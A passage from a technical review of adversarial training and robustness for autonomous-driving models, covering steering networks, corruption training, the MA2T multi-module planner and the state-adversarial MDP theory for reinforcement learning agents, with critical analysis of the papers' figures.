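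Deng and colleagues attribute IT-FGSM's poor performance to its simple use of the gradient's sign, but its smaller perturbation budget probably matters as much. IT-FGSM had a step parameter of 0.01, so five steps could change a pixel value by at most 0.05, while the AdvGAN perturbations could reach 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

For adversarial training, the team generated perturbed images with one attack, added them to the training set and retrained the network. They repeated this for each combination of network and attack. The table gives the range over the five retrained versions of each network.

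| Network | Clean RMSE, original | Clean RMSE, retrained | IT-FGSM success, original | IT-FGSM success, retrained | Opt success, original | Opt success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.0962 | 0.0888–0.1029 | 59.2% | 39.3–53.2% | 91.2% | 90.3–96.8% |
| DAVE-2 | 0.1055 | 0.1118–0.1162 | 31.8% | 11.2–16.0% | 99.3% | 90.3–99.6% |
| VGG16 | 0.0906 | 0.0788–0.0922 | 16.2% | 3.1–7.3% | 95.8% | 96.8–100% |

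Retraining clearly helped against IT-FGSM. The paper reports that it also helped against Opt, but the gain was slight, and Opt's success rate against VGG16 went up. The four stronger attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time against every retrained network.

Adversarial training had a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy on clean images. DAVE-2, the smallest network, became 6% to 10% less accurate in all five cases, while four of the five retrained versions of VGG16 became more accurate, one of them by 13%. Larger networks may have more room to fit both clean and adversarial images, but three networks are too few to tell.

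These results provide little evidence about min-max training, because the perturbed images were generated in a separate step before retraining. Each network therefore learned to handle perturbations designed for an earlier version of itself. An attacker can compute new perturbations for the retrained network that were not in its training data. Min-max training avoids this by recomputing the perturbations as the weights change.

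The other three defenses failed in different ways:

- **Defensive distillation** trains a new network to reproduce both the outputs of the old one and the values in its last hidden layer. It reduced IT-FGSM's success on Epoch from about 60% to nearly 10% and also helped against Opt, but it did not stop the other three. Deng and colleagues attribute this to smoother gradients, which are no obstacle to an attack that has learned which features of the road matter. They give no clean error for the distilled networks.
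- **Feature squeezing** runs the network a second time on a simplified image, with fewer colors or a median filter, and raises an alarm if the two angles differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 it detected almost every attacked image, but it also flagged 40% of ordinary ones. With a threshold of 0.05 it detected 78% and flagged 5%. At 20 frames a second, 5% still means one false alarm every second on average.
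- **Hardware monitoring** looks for unusual load on the car's graphics processor, on the assumption that the attacker's software runs there. IT-FGSM and Opt delayed each prediction by 0.04 to 0.24 seconds, so a monitor could notice them. The universal perturbations added almost nothing, because the attacker computes them in advance.

Feature squeezing and hardware monitoring leave the steering network unchanged, so they can worsen driving on clean inputs only through false alarms and the car's response to them.

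Deng and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, reusing perturbations computed on one network against another. These succeeded only 4% of the time on average, so the team advises companies to keep their networks secret. But the rate varied widely, and Opt_uni perturbations computed on VGG16 fooled DAVE-2 in 30% of cases. The three networks also have quite different designs, and an attacker who knows the target's general design could build a closer substitute. Zeng and colleagues later found that perturbed images carried over between policies with the same kind of backbone. Secrecy offers some protection, but the shuttle operator can't rely on it, because it assumes that a thief can take a similar vehicle apart.

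### Training on image corruptions

Fog, glare, dirt and sensor noise will affect every shuttle, whether or not anyone attacks it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) applies the min-max idea to these conditions. The method picks the worst corruption from a fixed list, so the search needs no gradients.

The nine types of image perturbation are blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness channels. They chose the strengths using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ according to a standard vision network. This gave them a common scale for blur and color, and they placed more levels where the steering accuracy changed fastest.

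In each training round, the code tests the current network on nine corruption types at every strength and picks the strength of each type that hurts the network most. It then trains the network on the nine resulting datasets combined with the clean one. After the last round, the network trains on clean images only, and the code stops if overall accuracy on clean and corrupted images starts to fall. This stage is meant to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness.

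The score is mean accuracy, the share of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 of the correct steering angle, averaged over the thresholds. On SullyChen, a public dataset of recorded driving, the DAVE-2 network scored 2.1 percentage points higher on clean images than with ordinary training. Adding all the corrupted images to the training set lowered the score by 0.4 points, and perturbing the network's internal feature statistics lowered it by 0.7.

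Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, found a cheaper way. AutoJoin corrupts each image as it enters training, so nobody has to prepare the corrupted datasets in advance. It cycles through 15 corruptions (the six color channels count twice, once lighter and once darker) and picks a random strength between zero and a ceiling c. The ceiling starts at zero and rises by 0.1 after each epoch (one pass through the data) in which the loss improves. The network also gets a temporary decoder, which tries to rebuild the clean image from the network's internal features. The loss is

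$$L = \lambda_1\, \ell_2(x', x) + \lambda_2\, \ell_1(a_p, a_t)$$

where x′ is the rebuilt image, x is the clean image, and a_p and a_t are the predicted and true steering angles. For three of the four datasets the steering term has ten times the weight of the image term. After training, the developer removes the decoder, so the network in the car is no slower than before.

The table gives mean absolute steering errors for the DAVE-2 network on SullyChen, apparently in degrees. "Combined" images combine several corruptions, and "unseen" images have corruptions, such as snow and motion blur, that were not in the training list. The row for random corruptions comes from a later version of the paper, in which Villarreal and colleagues trained the ordinary network on all 15 types of corruption at random strengths.

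| Training | Clean | One corruption | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 3.35 | 11.33 | 25.03 | 10.94 |
| Random corruptions | 4.73 | 5.97 | 11.93 | 7.24 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3.08 | 3.76 | 16.27 | 6.01 |
| AutoJoin without the decoder | 3.09 | 3.81 | 11.90 | 5.33 |
| AutoJoin | 2.86 | 3.53 | 11.21 | 5.12 |

Random corruptions cut the error on corrupted images by roughly a third to a half, but they raised the clean error by 41%. AutoJoin reduced both errors. Its clean error is 3.09 even without the decoder, which the paper presents as its core idea. Most of the gain probably comes from gradually increasing the strength of the corruptions, which lets the network learn to steer before it has to cope with bad images. A developer who wants only one part of AutoJoin should probably start with this gradual increase.

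The range of strengths also involves a trade-off. Raising the maximum by 20% reduced the error on combined corruptions from 11.21 to 9.88 but increased the clean error from 2.86 to 3.29. Raising the minimum from zero to 0.1, so that no image was completely clean, increased the clean error to 3.10.

Results on other datasets are more mixed. On Honda's recordings, with a larger network, the method of Shen and colleagues had the lowest clean error (0.93, against 1.12 for AutoJoin and 1.63 for ordinary training), while AutoJoin did better on unseen corruptions. On Waymo's recordings, the clean error was about 18 for both methods and 19.5 for ordinary training, so neither method made the network accurate. AutoJoin trains much faster, taking 109 seconds per epoch on the Honda data against 759 for the method of Shen and colleagues.

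Corruption training can improve clean accuracy, even though the linear example predicts a loss, because the corruptions do not depend on the network's weights. A darker image still shows the road, so learning to steer from it also helps with ordinary driving. These scores are all open-loop, and Villarreal and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested AutoJoin in a real vehicle.

### Why resistance to corruption is not resistance to an attacker

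In a linear model with weights spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 color image, random noise pushes some pixels up and others down, so its effects on the steering command mostly cancel. An attacker pushes every pixel in the direction that increases the error, which moves the command about 220 times (√49,152) as far as noise of the same size per pixel typically does. With a change of 4 grey levels per pixel and correct steering weights, noise typically moves the command by 0.00007 and the attacker moves it by 0.0157.

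Training on noise therefore gives the network very little experience of the changes an attacker would choose. The other corruptions have the same limit because each has only a few adjustable settings, such as strength or blur width, whereas a pixel attack can choose 49,152 values separately. Even the worst setting of a corruption is the worst of only a few options.

Villarreal and colleagues tested AutoJoin against FGSM and PGD, using attack images computed on a network trained only on clean data. They showed the same images to every defended network. On Audi's driving dataset, with a budget of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels), FGSM images reduced the ordinary network's mean accuracy from 78% to 50% and AutoJoin's from 85% to 81%. An attacker with AutoJoin's weights would compute new images for AutoJoin itself. Reused images can be a weak test of robustness, since Deng and colleagues found that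 reused perturbations often failed even against undefended networks.

The attack may also have been weak. PGD should do at least as much harm as FGSM with the same budget, but it did slightly less against the ordinary network at four of the five budgets.

The shuttle operator can use both kinds of training. Training on gradually stronger corruptions would prepare the network for dirt and weather, and training on PGD perturbations would prepare it for the intruder on the video link. Robustness to each needs a separate test, because a good score on one does not reliably predict a good score on the other.

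### Attention modules

Another option is to change the network's design. In *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022) added attention modules, which learn a mask that strengthens some image features and weakens others. They did not train on perturbed images. One network's mean squared error fell from 0.053 to about 0.049 (6.8%) on clean images and from 4.76 to 2.58 under PGD.

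The error under attack is still about 50 times the clean error. The angles are in radians, so 2.58 corresponds to a typical error of about 92 degrees, which is too large for any car to drive with. The attack budget ε is also hard to interpret, because raising it from 0.01 to 3 increased the error only to 2.70. The modules look worthwhile for their accuracy, but they don't defend against an attacker.

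### Work since 2025

Recent research seems to have focused more on testing steering networks than on new ways of training them. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) ran DAVE-2 in closed loop in two simulators, Udacity's and Donkey Car, a platform for small model cars. Most corruptions made it drive worse, but the same corruption could be harmful for one model and mild for another, so a fixed list like the one Shen and colleagues used may need adjusting for each network. The study also fine-tuned DAVE-2 on corrupted images from randomly generated roads for one epoch, compared with 500 for AutoJoin. For a separate network that labels the parts of a road scene, fine-tuning on corrupted images raised the overlap with the correct labels from 0.36 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.38 to 0.65 in rain.

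Standards for judging attacks have also risen. Sahu and colleagues criticize earlier work on regression driving models for testing offline, on images from a single front camera, and for counting any steering change above a threshold as a success whether or not it would lead to a traffic violation. The criticism of thresholds applies to the 0.3 used by Deng and colleagues. It also applies to defenses, since a defense that reduces the success rate at 0.3 might leave many errors of 0.25, which could take a car out of its lane if they persisted.

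The training methods are also spreading to models that output a path. *DriveSuprim* (2025) uses rotated and corrupted images to train a planner that selects from candidate paths, partly because ordinary recordings contain too few turns. It claims to be the first study to use corruption-style augmentation for end-to-end driving models, although Shen and colleagues had used it for steering networks four years earlier. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies FGSM and PGD to path-prediction models trained on recordings from a full-size Audi Q8. The attacks alter the model's state input instead of its camera pixels, and the paper describes the robustness of such models as underexplored.

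## Adversarial training of planners made of several modules

Unlike the shuttle's steering network, which has one output and one loss, a multi-module planner such as UniAD has a separate loss for each module. This makes the worst perturbation harder to define, because the one that is worst for one module may barely affect another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their method, Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training (MA2T), as the first adversarial training for such planners. It adds noise between the modules as well as to the camera images, and it adjusts the weight of each module's loss during training.

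### Why noise on the images alone fits poorly

A developer could apply the min-max objective to UniAD directly by perturbing the camera images and retraining the whole network. The attack would need a loss to maximize, and UniAD has separate losses for tracking, mapping, motion forecasts, occupancy and the planned path. These losses measure different things in different units, and their gradients can have opposite signs at the same pixel.

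Take an image of three pixels and two of the losses. Suppose the tracking loss has the gradient (4, −3, 2) and the planning loss has the gradient (−1, −1, 1). The effect of an FGSM step of size ε depends on which loss the attack increases:

| Loss that the attack increases | Direction of the pixel changes | Rise in tracking loss | Rise in planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | (−, −, +) | ε | 3ε |
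| Tracking only | (+, −, +) | 9ε | ε |
| Sum of both | (+, −, +) | 9ε | ε |

The sum has the gradient (3, −4, 3), so the attack on the sum is identical to the attack on tracking. It raises the planning loss by only a third of the possible increase. Training on these images would mostly make the planner's tracking more robust. Attacking the planning loss alone would expose the tracking module to only mild perturbations.

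The same conflict affects the weight updates. UniAD's modules share the network that converts camera images into a bird's-eye-view map, so an update that makes tracking more robust can make planning less accurate.

Some modules also affect the plan more than others. In UniAD, the planner directly uses the motion module's summary of the car's own situation, while information from the lane map reaches it mainly through the motion forecasts. If a training method treats all errors alike, much of the training may go toward errors that hardly change the car's path.

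### Noise at five points

MA2T perturbs the input of each of UniAD's five modules. The first perturbation goes on the camera images, and the other four go on the features that enter the later modules. The perturbation budgets are 0.8 for the first module and 0.1 for each of the others. All five perturbations δ₁ to δ₅ work toward one goal, which is to increase the total loss of the planner:

$$(\delta_1^*, \dots, \delta_5^*) = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_i} L_{total}(x, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_5)$$

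Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a weighted sum of the five module losses on these perturbed inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, L_i(x, \delta_1^*, \dots, \delta_5^*; \theta)$$

The extra noise points need little extra computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient at all five.

Using the total loss stops the perturbations from working against each other. For example, noise at the motion module's input can raise the total by worsening the forecasts, the occupancy prediction or the path. Noise at the planner's input also partly solves the problem in the three-pixel example. No module comes after the planner, so this noise can raise the total only by raising the planning loss, however large the tracking loss is.

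The budgets are hard to interpret. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.8 would be 204 grey levels, enough to wipe out the picture, so the 0.8 presumably refers to some other scale. It can't be compared directly with the 8/255 used in other studies. The budget of 0.1 for the internal features has no physical unit.

Training on feature noise also doesn't guarantee protection against image noise. Suppose an image perturbation within the attacker's budget shifts some of the values entering the motion module by 0.4. Training with noise of 0.1 there covers only a quarter of the shift. If the largest shift were 0.02, the training noise would be five times as large as necessary and might needlessly reduce accuracy. A developer could attack the images alone, measure how far the features move at each interface, and set the noise budgets from those measurements.

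The idea of noise between modules comes from an attack that an overlapping team presented earlier the same year in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Zeng and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues both object that such attacks need unrealistic access to the model. This objection matters less for training, where the noise is used to train each module to handle bad input from the one before it. It matters more for testing, because a good score against module-wise noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can only change the images.

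Errors can also pass between modules in much smaller systems. A University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, studies an agent with a lane detector followed by a network that predicts the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lane. An attack on the image reaches the steering network both directly and through the lane detector's mistakes.

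### Adjusting the weight of each module

The second part of MA2T, Dynamic Weight Accumulation Adaptation, sets the loss weights w₁ to w₅ during training. It tracks how quickly each module's loss is falling, accumulates these rates, and uses them to update the weights.

The simplest rule of this general kind, known in multi-task learning as dynamic weight averaging, shows the mechanism. It has no accumulation. The first step computes a ratio for each module, which is its latest loss divided by the one before:

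$$r_i = \frac{L_i(t-1)}{L_i(t-2)}$$

A ratio of 0.90 means that the loss fell by 10%, and a ratio of 1 means that it did not fall. The second step turns the ratios into weights that average 1:

$$w_i = \frac{N\, e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

Here N is the number of modules, and a larger T makes the weights more even. A common choice is T = 2. The table shows one round for five modules with made-up losses.

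| Module | Earlier loss | Latest loss | Ratio | e^(ratio/2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 1.608 | 1.000 |
| Mapping | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.568 | 0.975 |
| Motion | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.649 | 1.025 |
| Occupancy | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.584 | 0.985 |
| Planning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.632 | 1.015 |

The motion module made no progress, so its loss gets the largest weight in the next round. The weights depend only on each loss's rate of change, so a module cannot dominate them just by having large losses.

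MA2T weights losses by their accumulated progress, which makes the weights less sensitive to noisy batches than a rule that looks only at the latest step. Suppose the mapping loss falls by 10% in one round while the motion loss stays level, and the reverse happens in the next round. The latest-step rule would swap the two weights, while a rule based on accumulated progress would make them equal, because each loss has fallen by 10% overall.

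The MA2T paper defines the loss ratio differently in its equation and its algorithm, which makes the method harder to reimplement. Dividing the latest loss by the earlier one favors modules that lag behind, whereas the inverse ratio would favor modules already improving fastest.

In practice the weights stayed between 0.981 and 1.023 throughout, within 2.3% of their starting values, so fixed weights of 1 would probably have given nearly the same planner. If MA2T is better than ordinary adversarial training, the reason is more likely the noise at the module inputs.

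### Results on recorded driving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned existing planners on perturbed inputs for three epochs of about a day each. The nuScenes training set has about 28,000 labeled moments, so training took roughly three seconds per moment in each epoch.

The table gives the average L2 error in meters on nuScenes for two planners before and after this fine-tuning. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that was designed for image classifiers and needs no manual tuning.

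| Planner | Input | Original | After MA2T | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Clean | 1.08 | 1.28 | +0.20 (+19%) |
| UniAD | PGD, l-infinity | 2.43 | 1.72 | −0.71 (−29%) |
| VAD | Clean | 0.73 | 1.08 | +0.35 (+48%) |
| VAD | AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.24 | −0.11 (−8%) |

MA2T clearly helped UniAD, lowering its error under PGD by 71 centimeters while raising its clean error by 20. The tradeoff looks poor for VAD, whose clean error rose by about three times as much as its error under attack fell. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The two planners also faced different attacks in these rows, so the table does not show that MA2T suits UniAD's design better than VAD's.

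The change in the gap between clean and attacked error overstates how much adversarial training helped VAD. AutoAttack added 62 centimeters to the clean error before training and 16 afterwards, but 35 centimeters of that 46-centimeter reduction come from worse clean driving.

VAD's clean error after training is also higher than the 0.83 m that Li and colleagues measured for continuing straight ahead. The two studies probably computed the error the same way, since their figures for the original VAD are almost identical. If so, VAD after MA2T plans worse in ordinary traffic than a rule that ignores the cameras. The average does not show where the extra error occurs, so a developer would need to check bends and junctions separately.

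The UniAD and VAD rows are probably not comparable. UniAD's original error of 1.08 m is close to the figure Hu and colleagues reported, which suggests it was measured with their protocol and not the one used for VAD.

The paper compares MA2T with two other forms of adversarial training, F-AT and training on PGD images, and claims margins of 5% to 10% over its baselines across white-box and black-box attacks. However, both baselines beat MA2T when the attack on UniAD is FGSM. The black-box tests reuse perturbations computed on a different model. Such attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, so success against them is weaker evidence of robustness. After training, a few of the errors under attack are lower than the clean error, which is a common sign of a weak attack.

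Some of the paper's other figures do not agree with each other. The improvements of 0.64 m and 0.58 m given in the text do not match the main table of results. The paper also includes ablations, which remove or freeze one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Some varied the noise at the five points, and others froze some modules during training. One ablation gives errors of 1.23 m and 1.31 m, while the main table gives 1.72 m for the trained UniAD. The two ablation errors differ by 8 cm, but the unexplained gap to the main table is at least 41 cm. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for deciding which noise points to keep.

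A developer could rerun the comparison by fine-tuning UniAD once with noise on the images alone and once with noise at all five points. Attacking both versions only through the images would show whether the internal noise helps against a realistic attacker. With weights fixed at 1, the two runs would take about six days of training in total.

### Results in closed loop

Zhang and colleagues also tested the planners in CARLA. The table gives driving scores.

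| Planner | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | After MA2T, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The attack lowered UniAD's score by only 1.51 points, and adversarial training recovered 0.95 of them. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On a benchmark with 220 routes, such as Bench2Drive, a single collision with a vehicle on an otherwise perfect route lowers the average by 0.18 points, so 0.95 points correspond to about five such collisions. Repeating the runs with different traffic would show how much the score varies by chance.

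The attack lowered VAD's score by 12.08 points. The paper's table gives the trained VAD a score of 35.39, which would mean training recovered 9.75 of those points, or 81%. The paper's text gives 26.87 instead, which would mean training recovered 1.23 points, or 10%. The case for MA2T in closed loop depends largely on which score is correct.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how the trained planners score without an attack, so the defense's effect on ordinary closed-loop driving is unknown. The attacked scores give a rough bound. If an attack can only make driving worse, the trained UniAD would score at least 38.86 without one and would have lost at most 0.56 points. By the table, VAD would have lost at most 2.33. These losses are surprisingly small next to the 48% increase in VAD's open-loop error, possibly because that error measures distance from a human's path, and a car can drive safely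 some way from it. The bound isn't firm, though, because Sahu and colleagues saw some attacked runs in CARLA score higher than clean ones.

Both planners were also weak drivers to begin with. More recent models do far better in closed loop. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BevAD, a planner that finishes 72.7% of Bench2Drive's routes without a violation. Holtz and colleagues also found that designs which excel in open-loop tests often don't drive well in closed loop.

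This affects what the MA2T results can predict. A car that already collides or stalls on many routes has less performance to lose, whether to an attack or to adversarial training. Both could do considerably more harm to a planner that usually finishes its route.

MA2T appears to remain a preprint. As of June 2026, the website of its first author, Tianyuan Zhang, did not list it among the publications, although the site mentions several papers accepted in 2025 without giving their titles. Peer review might have caught the mismatched figures, so they warrant more caution than usual.

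### Planners that select from candidate paths

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adversarially trained a generative driving planner, such as DiffusionDrive or GTRS, against perturbed camera images. Work on these planners has so far concentrated on attacks. The closest thing to a defense is GTRS-Aug, which was trained on augmented images. When Bouzidi and colleagues pasted their adversarial patch into the scenes of one driving log, GTRS-Aug lost 10% of its driving score, the smallest loss among the four planners, which they suggest is due to its training. Across all the test logs, however, it lost 7.4%, more than GTRS-DP (2.9%) and GTRS-Dense (3.3%), so its apparent advantage may come from the choice of log.

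Their attack does show what adversarial training for such planners would involve. The first obstacle is that the planner picks the highest-scoring path, and a choice like this has no useful gradient. Bouzidi and colleagues replace it, while computing the attack, with a weighted average of all the candidate paths:

$$\hat{\tau}_\beta = \sum_v \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, \ell_v)\, \tau^{(v)}$$

Here ℓ is the score of candidate path τ, and β controls how strongly the average favors the best score. In the earlier example, a safe path scores 0.71 and a path into the next lane scores 0.70. If the second path runs 3.5 meters to the side and β = 10, the safe path gets a weight of 0.525 and the other gets 0.475. The average then runs about 1.7 meters to the side, on the line between the lanes, which is a path the planner would never drive. With β = 1,000 the average lies almost exactly on the safe path,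 but the other candidate has so little weight that it barely affects the gradient. A developer would have to find a value between these extremes and then check that the perturbations change the path the planner selects.

The objective of the attack matters even more. MA2T attacks the total training loss, as did the PGD baseline that caused far fewer collisions than DERAIL. To find out why, Bouzidi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each attack's gradient and the direction that leads to a collision, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. On two driving logs, the similarity was 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL, but −0.02 and −0.07 for a competing attack that increases the planner's own training loss. The competing attack's perturbations were therefore essentially unrelated to collisions, and training on them would probably teach a planner little about handling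 dangerous ones.

The team also removed the forward, sideways and braking terms of DERAIL's objective one at a time and attacked again on a smaller set of scenes. Without the forward term, the collision rate fell from 63% to 41% for DiffusionDrive and from 49% to 18% for GTRS-Dense. Without the sideways term, DiffusionDrive left the road in 4% of the scenes instead of 41%. Each kind of accident therefore depends mainly on its own term, and a developer who trained against only one kind would probably leave the planner exposed to the others.

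More attack steps make the perturbations stronger but take longer to compute. Against GTRS-Aug, DERAIL caused collisions in 32% of the scenes with five steps, 44% with ten and 61% with fifty, compared with 11% without an attack. Training with five steps would take little compute, but the planner would rarely be trained on the worst perturbations. Computing one 20-step perturbation took one to two seconds on a mid-range graphics card. At that rate, perturbing 100,000 training images would take 28 to 56 hours per epoch, not counting the training itself, though faster hardware would shorten this.

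### Vision-language-action models

Some recent driving policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output actions. These policies also seem to lack adversarial training against perturbed images. The closest work is on robot arms.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains only the visual encoder, which turns images into features, and tests this on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA for robot arms. Training starts with a patch of random colors. For each batch of images and instructions, the algorithm improves the patch for a set number of steps, then updates the encoder to withstand it. The patch carries over from batch to batch, so it has to work on many images. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces it with a new random patch so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one particular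 patch.

This approach could suit driving because many driving VLAs also have a separate visual encoder. The batches contain no robot actions, so the method does not depend on how the model controls the machine. However, it covers patches but not faint noise over the whole image. It also leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the new encoder produces somewhat different features for clean road images, the later layers would receive inputs they were not trained on, and ordinary driving could suffer.

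*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defense that avoids retraining. It compares what the camera shows with what the robot's own sensors report about its position. The attacks in the same study show the need for a defense. When one attack added the image of a second robot arm to the scene, OpenVLA completed at most 7% of the tasks in any of four groups, and π0, another open-source model, completed between 25% and 61%.

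A car could make a similar check by comparing the motion visible in the camera images with the speed of its wheels. This would expose an attack that falsifies the car's movement, but it would probably miss a faint pattern that makes the planner ignore a pedestrian, because such a pattern leaves the apparent motion of the road unchanged.

A search for defenses of this kind can also turn up papers that use "adversarial training" in two other senses. *CoC-VLA* (2025) adversarially trains a driving VLA to transfer what it learned in simulation to real roads, with no attacker involved. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fine-tunes learned planners against hostile traffic rather than altered inputs.

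## Reinforcement learning with perturbed observations: theory and training methods

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, whereas a steering network learns to match human commands. The agent's actions also change the situations it meets later, so a false observation that is harmless at first can lead to a crash several seconds later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory of this case in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and most later defenses for such agents build on it.

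### The state-adversarial MDP

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the world is in state s, the agent takes action a, and the world moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The agent then receives a reward R. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The value V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from s, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

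The state-adversarial MDP adds an attacker who sees s and shows the agent another state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within ε of s. The agent chooses its action for ŝ, but the world moves on from the true s. Under the worst attacker, the value is

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Only the policy receives the false state ŝ. If a car is 20 meters behind another but measures 21, the policy chooses an acceleration for a 21-meter gap, while the car's motion is computed from the true 20-meter gap.

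The older theory of robust MDPs covers changes in dynamics. There the agent sees the true state, and the worst case is over a set P of possible transition probabilities:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \min_{p \in P} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

This suits worn brakes or a wet road. An agent trained for wet roads learns to brake early, but it will still brake too late if it overestimates the gap.

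### The worst attacker and the missing best policy

For a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary MDP in which the agent is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the choice of ŝ, its reward is −R, and the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a). Ordinary MDPs have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, so a deterministic worst attacker exists. Applying the first equation above repeatedly converges to the value under this attacker, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 230 rounds are enough to cut the error tenfold.

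The agent's side of the problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states arranged in a circle. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, and it earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The attacker can show it any of the three states. (The transitions printed in the paper do not match its reported values, but the rules given here do.) The table gives the value of four policies under the worst attacker, with γ = 0.99.

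| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attacker, the policy in the top row earns 100 from every state. The attacker reduces this to 0 by reporting state 1 as state 2 and the other two states as state 1, so the agent always takes the wrong action. Choosing actions by coin toss does better under attack because it ignores the observation, and no deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states.

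No policy is best from every state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay no matter what it observes, because the attacker would otherwise show it an observation that makes it move. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1. A developer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most. If the attacker has a smaller budget, this conflict arises only between states that the attacker can make look alike.

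### What the loss bound says

Zhang and colleagues also bound the value that an attacker can take away. They measure how much the policy's action probabilities change by the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never choose the same action. If D is the largest change that any permitted perturbation causes in any state, the loss of value is at most αD, with

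$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{max}$$

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99 the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 19,802 R_max. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, no policy can have a value above 100 R_max, and so none can lose more than that. The bound is informative only when D is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. That means an attacker could change at most one decision in 200.

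A short argument gives a tighter bound. Suppose two copies of the agent start in the same state, and only one receives false observations. They can share their random choices so that, while they are in the same state, they pick different actions with probability at most D. The misled copy loses no reward until their actions first differ, and at most 100 R_max from then on. Discounting this loss and summing over the possible times of the first difference, weighted by their probabilities, gives a total loss of at most 100D/(1 − γ(1 − D)) in units of R_max.

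| Largest change D | Paper's bound | Tighter bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 92 | 100 |

Even the tighter bound guarantees little unless the policy barely reacts to perturbations, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to keep D small than as a safety guarantee. The exception is an agent that always takes its top-rated action from a short list. Its D is either 0 or 1, so if no permitted perturbation changes its action in any state, the loss is zero.

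### Regularizing the policy

The bound suggests adding a penalty to the training loss for changes in action caused by observation perturbations within the budget. Zhang and colleagues added this penalty, weighted by κ, to three standard algorithms.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy that outputs a mean action μ(s) and adds random noise to it. With noise of standard deviation σ in every action, the SA-PPO penalty is

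$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\|^2$$

As with steering networks, the gradient of this change is zero at the starting point. SA-PPO avoids this problem either by adding random noise to the gradient steps, a method called SGLD, or by convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the change without searching for the worst case. SGLD can miss the worst perturbation, while the limit from convex relaxation always accounts for it but may be far too high.

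Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) outputs one action without noise, so D = 1 whenever two actions differ. SA-DDPG treats the action as if it had a little Gaussian noise and penalizes the distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖. The paper's formula for D with this noise gives twice the value that its definition implies. This doesn't matter in training, because κ absorbs the factor, but it would double any loss estimated from the bound.

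A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value Q(s,a) for each possible action and takes the highest. With a* for its choice in the true state, SA-DQN adds

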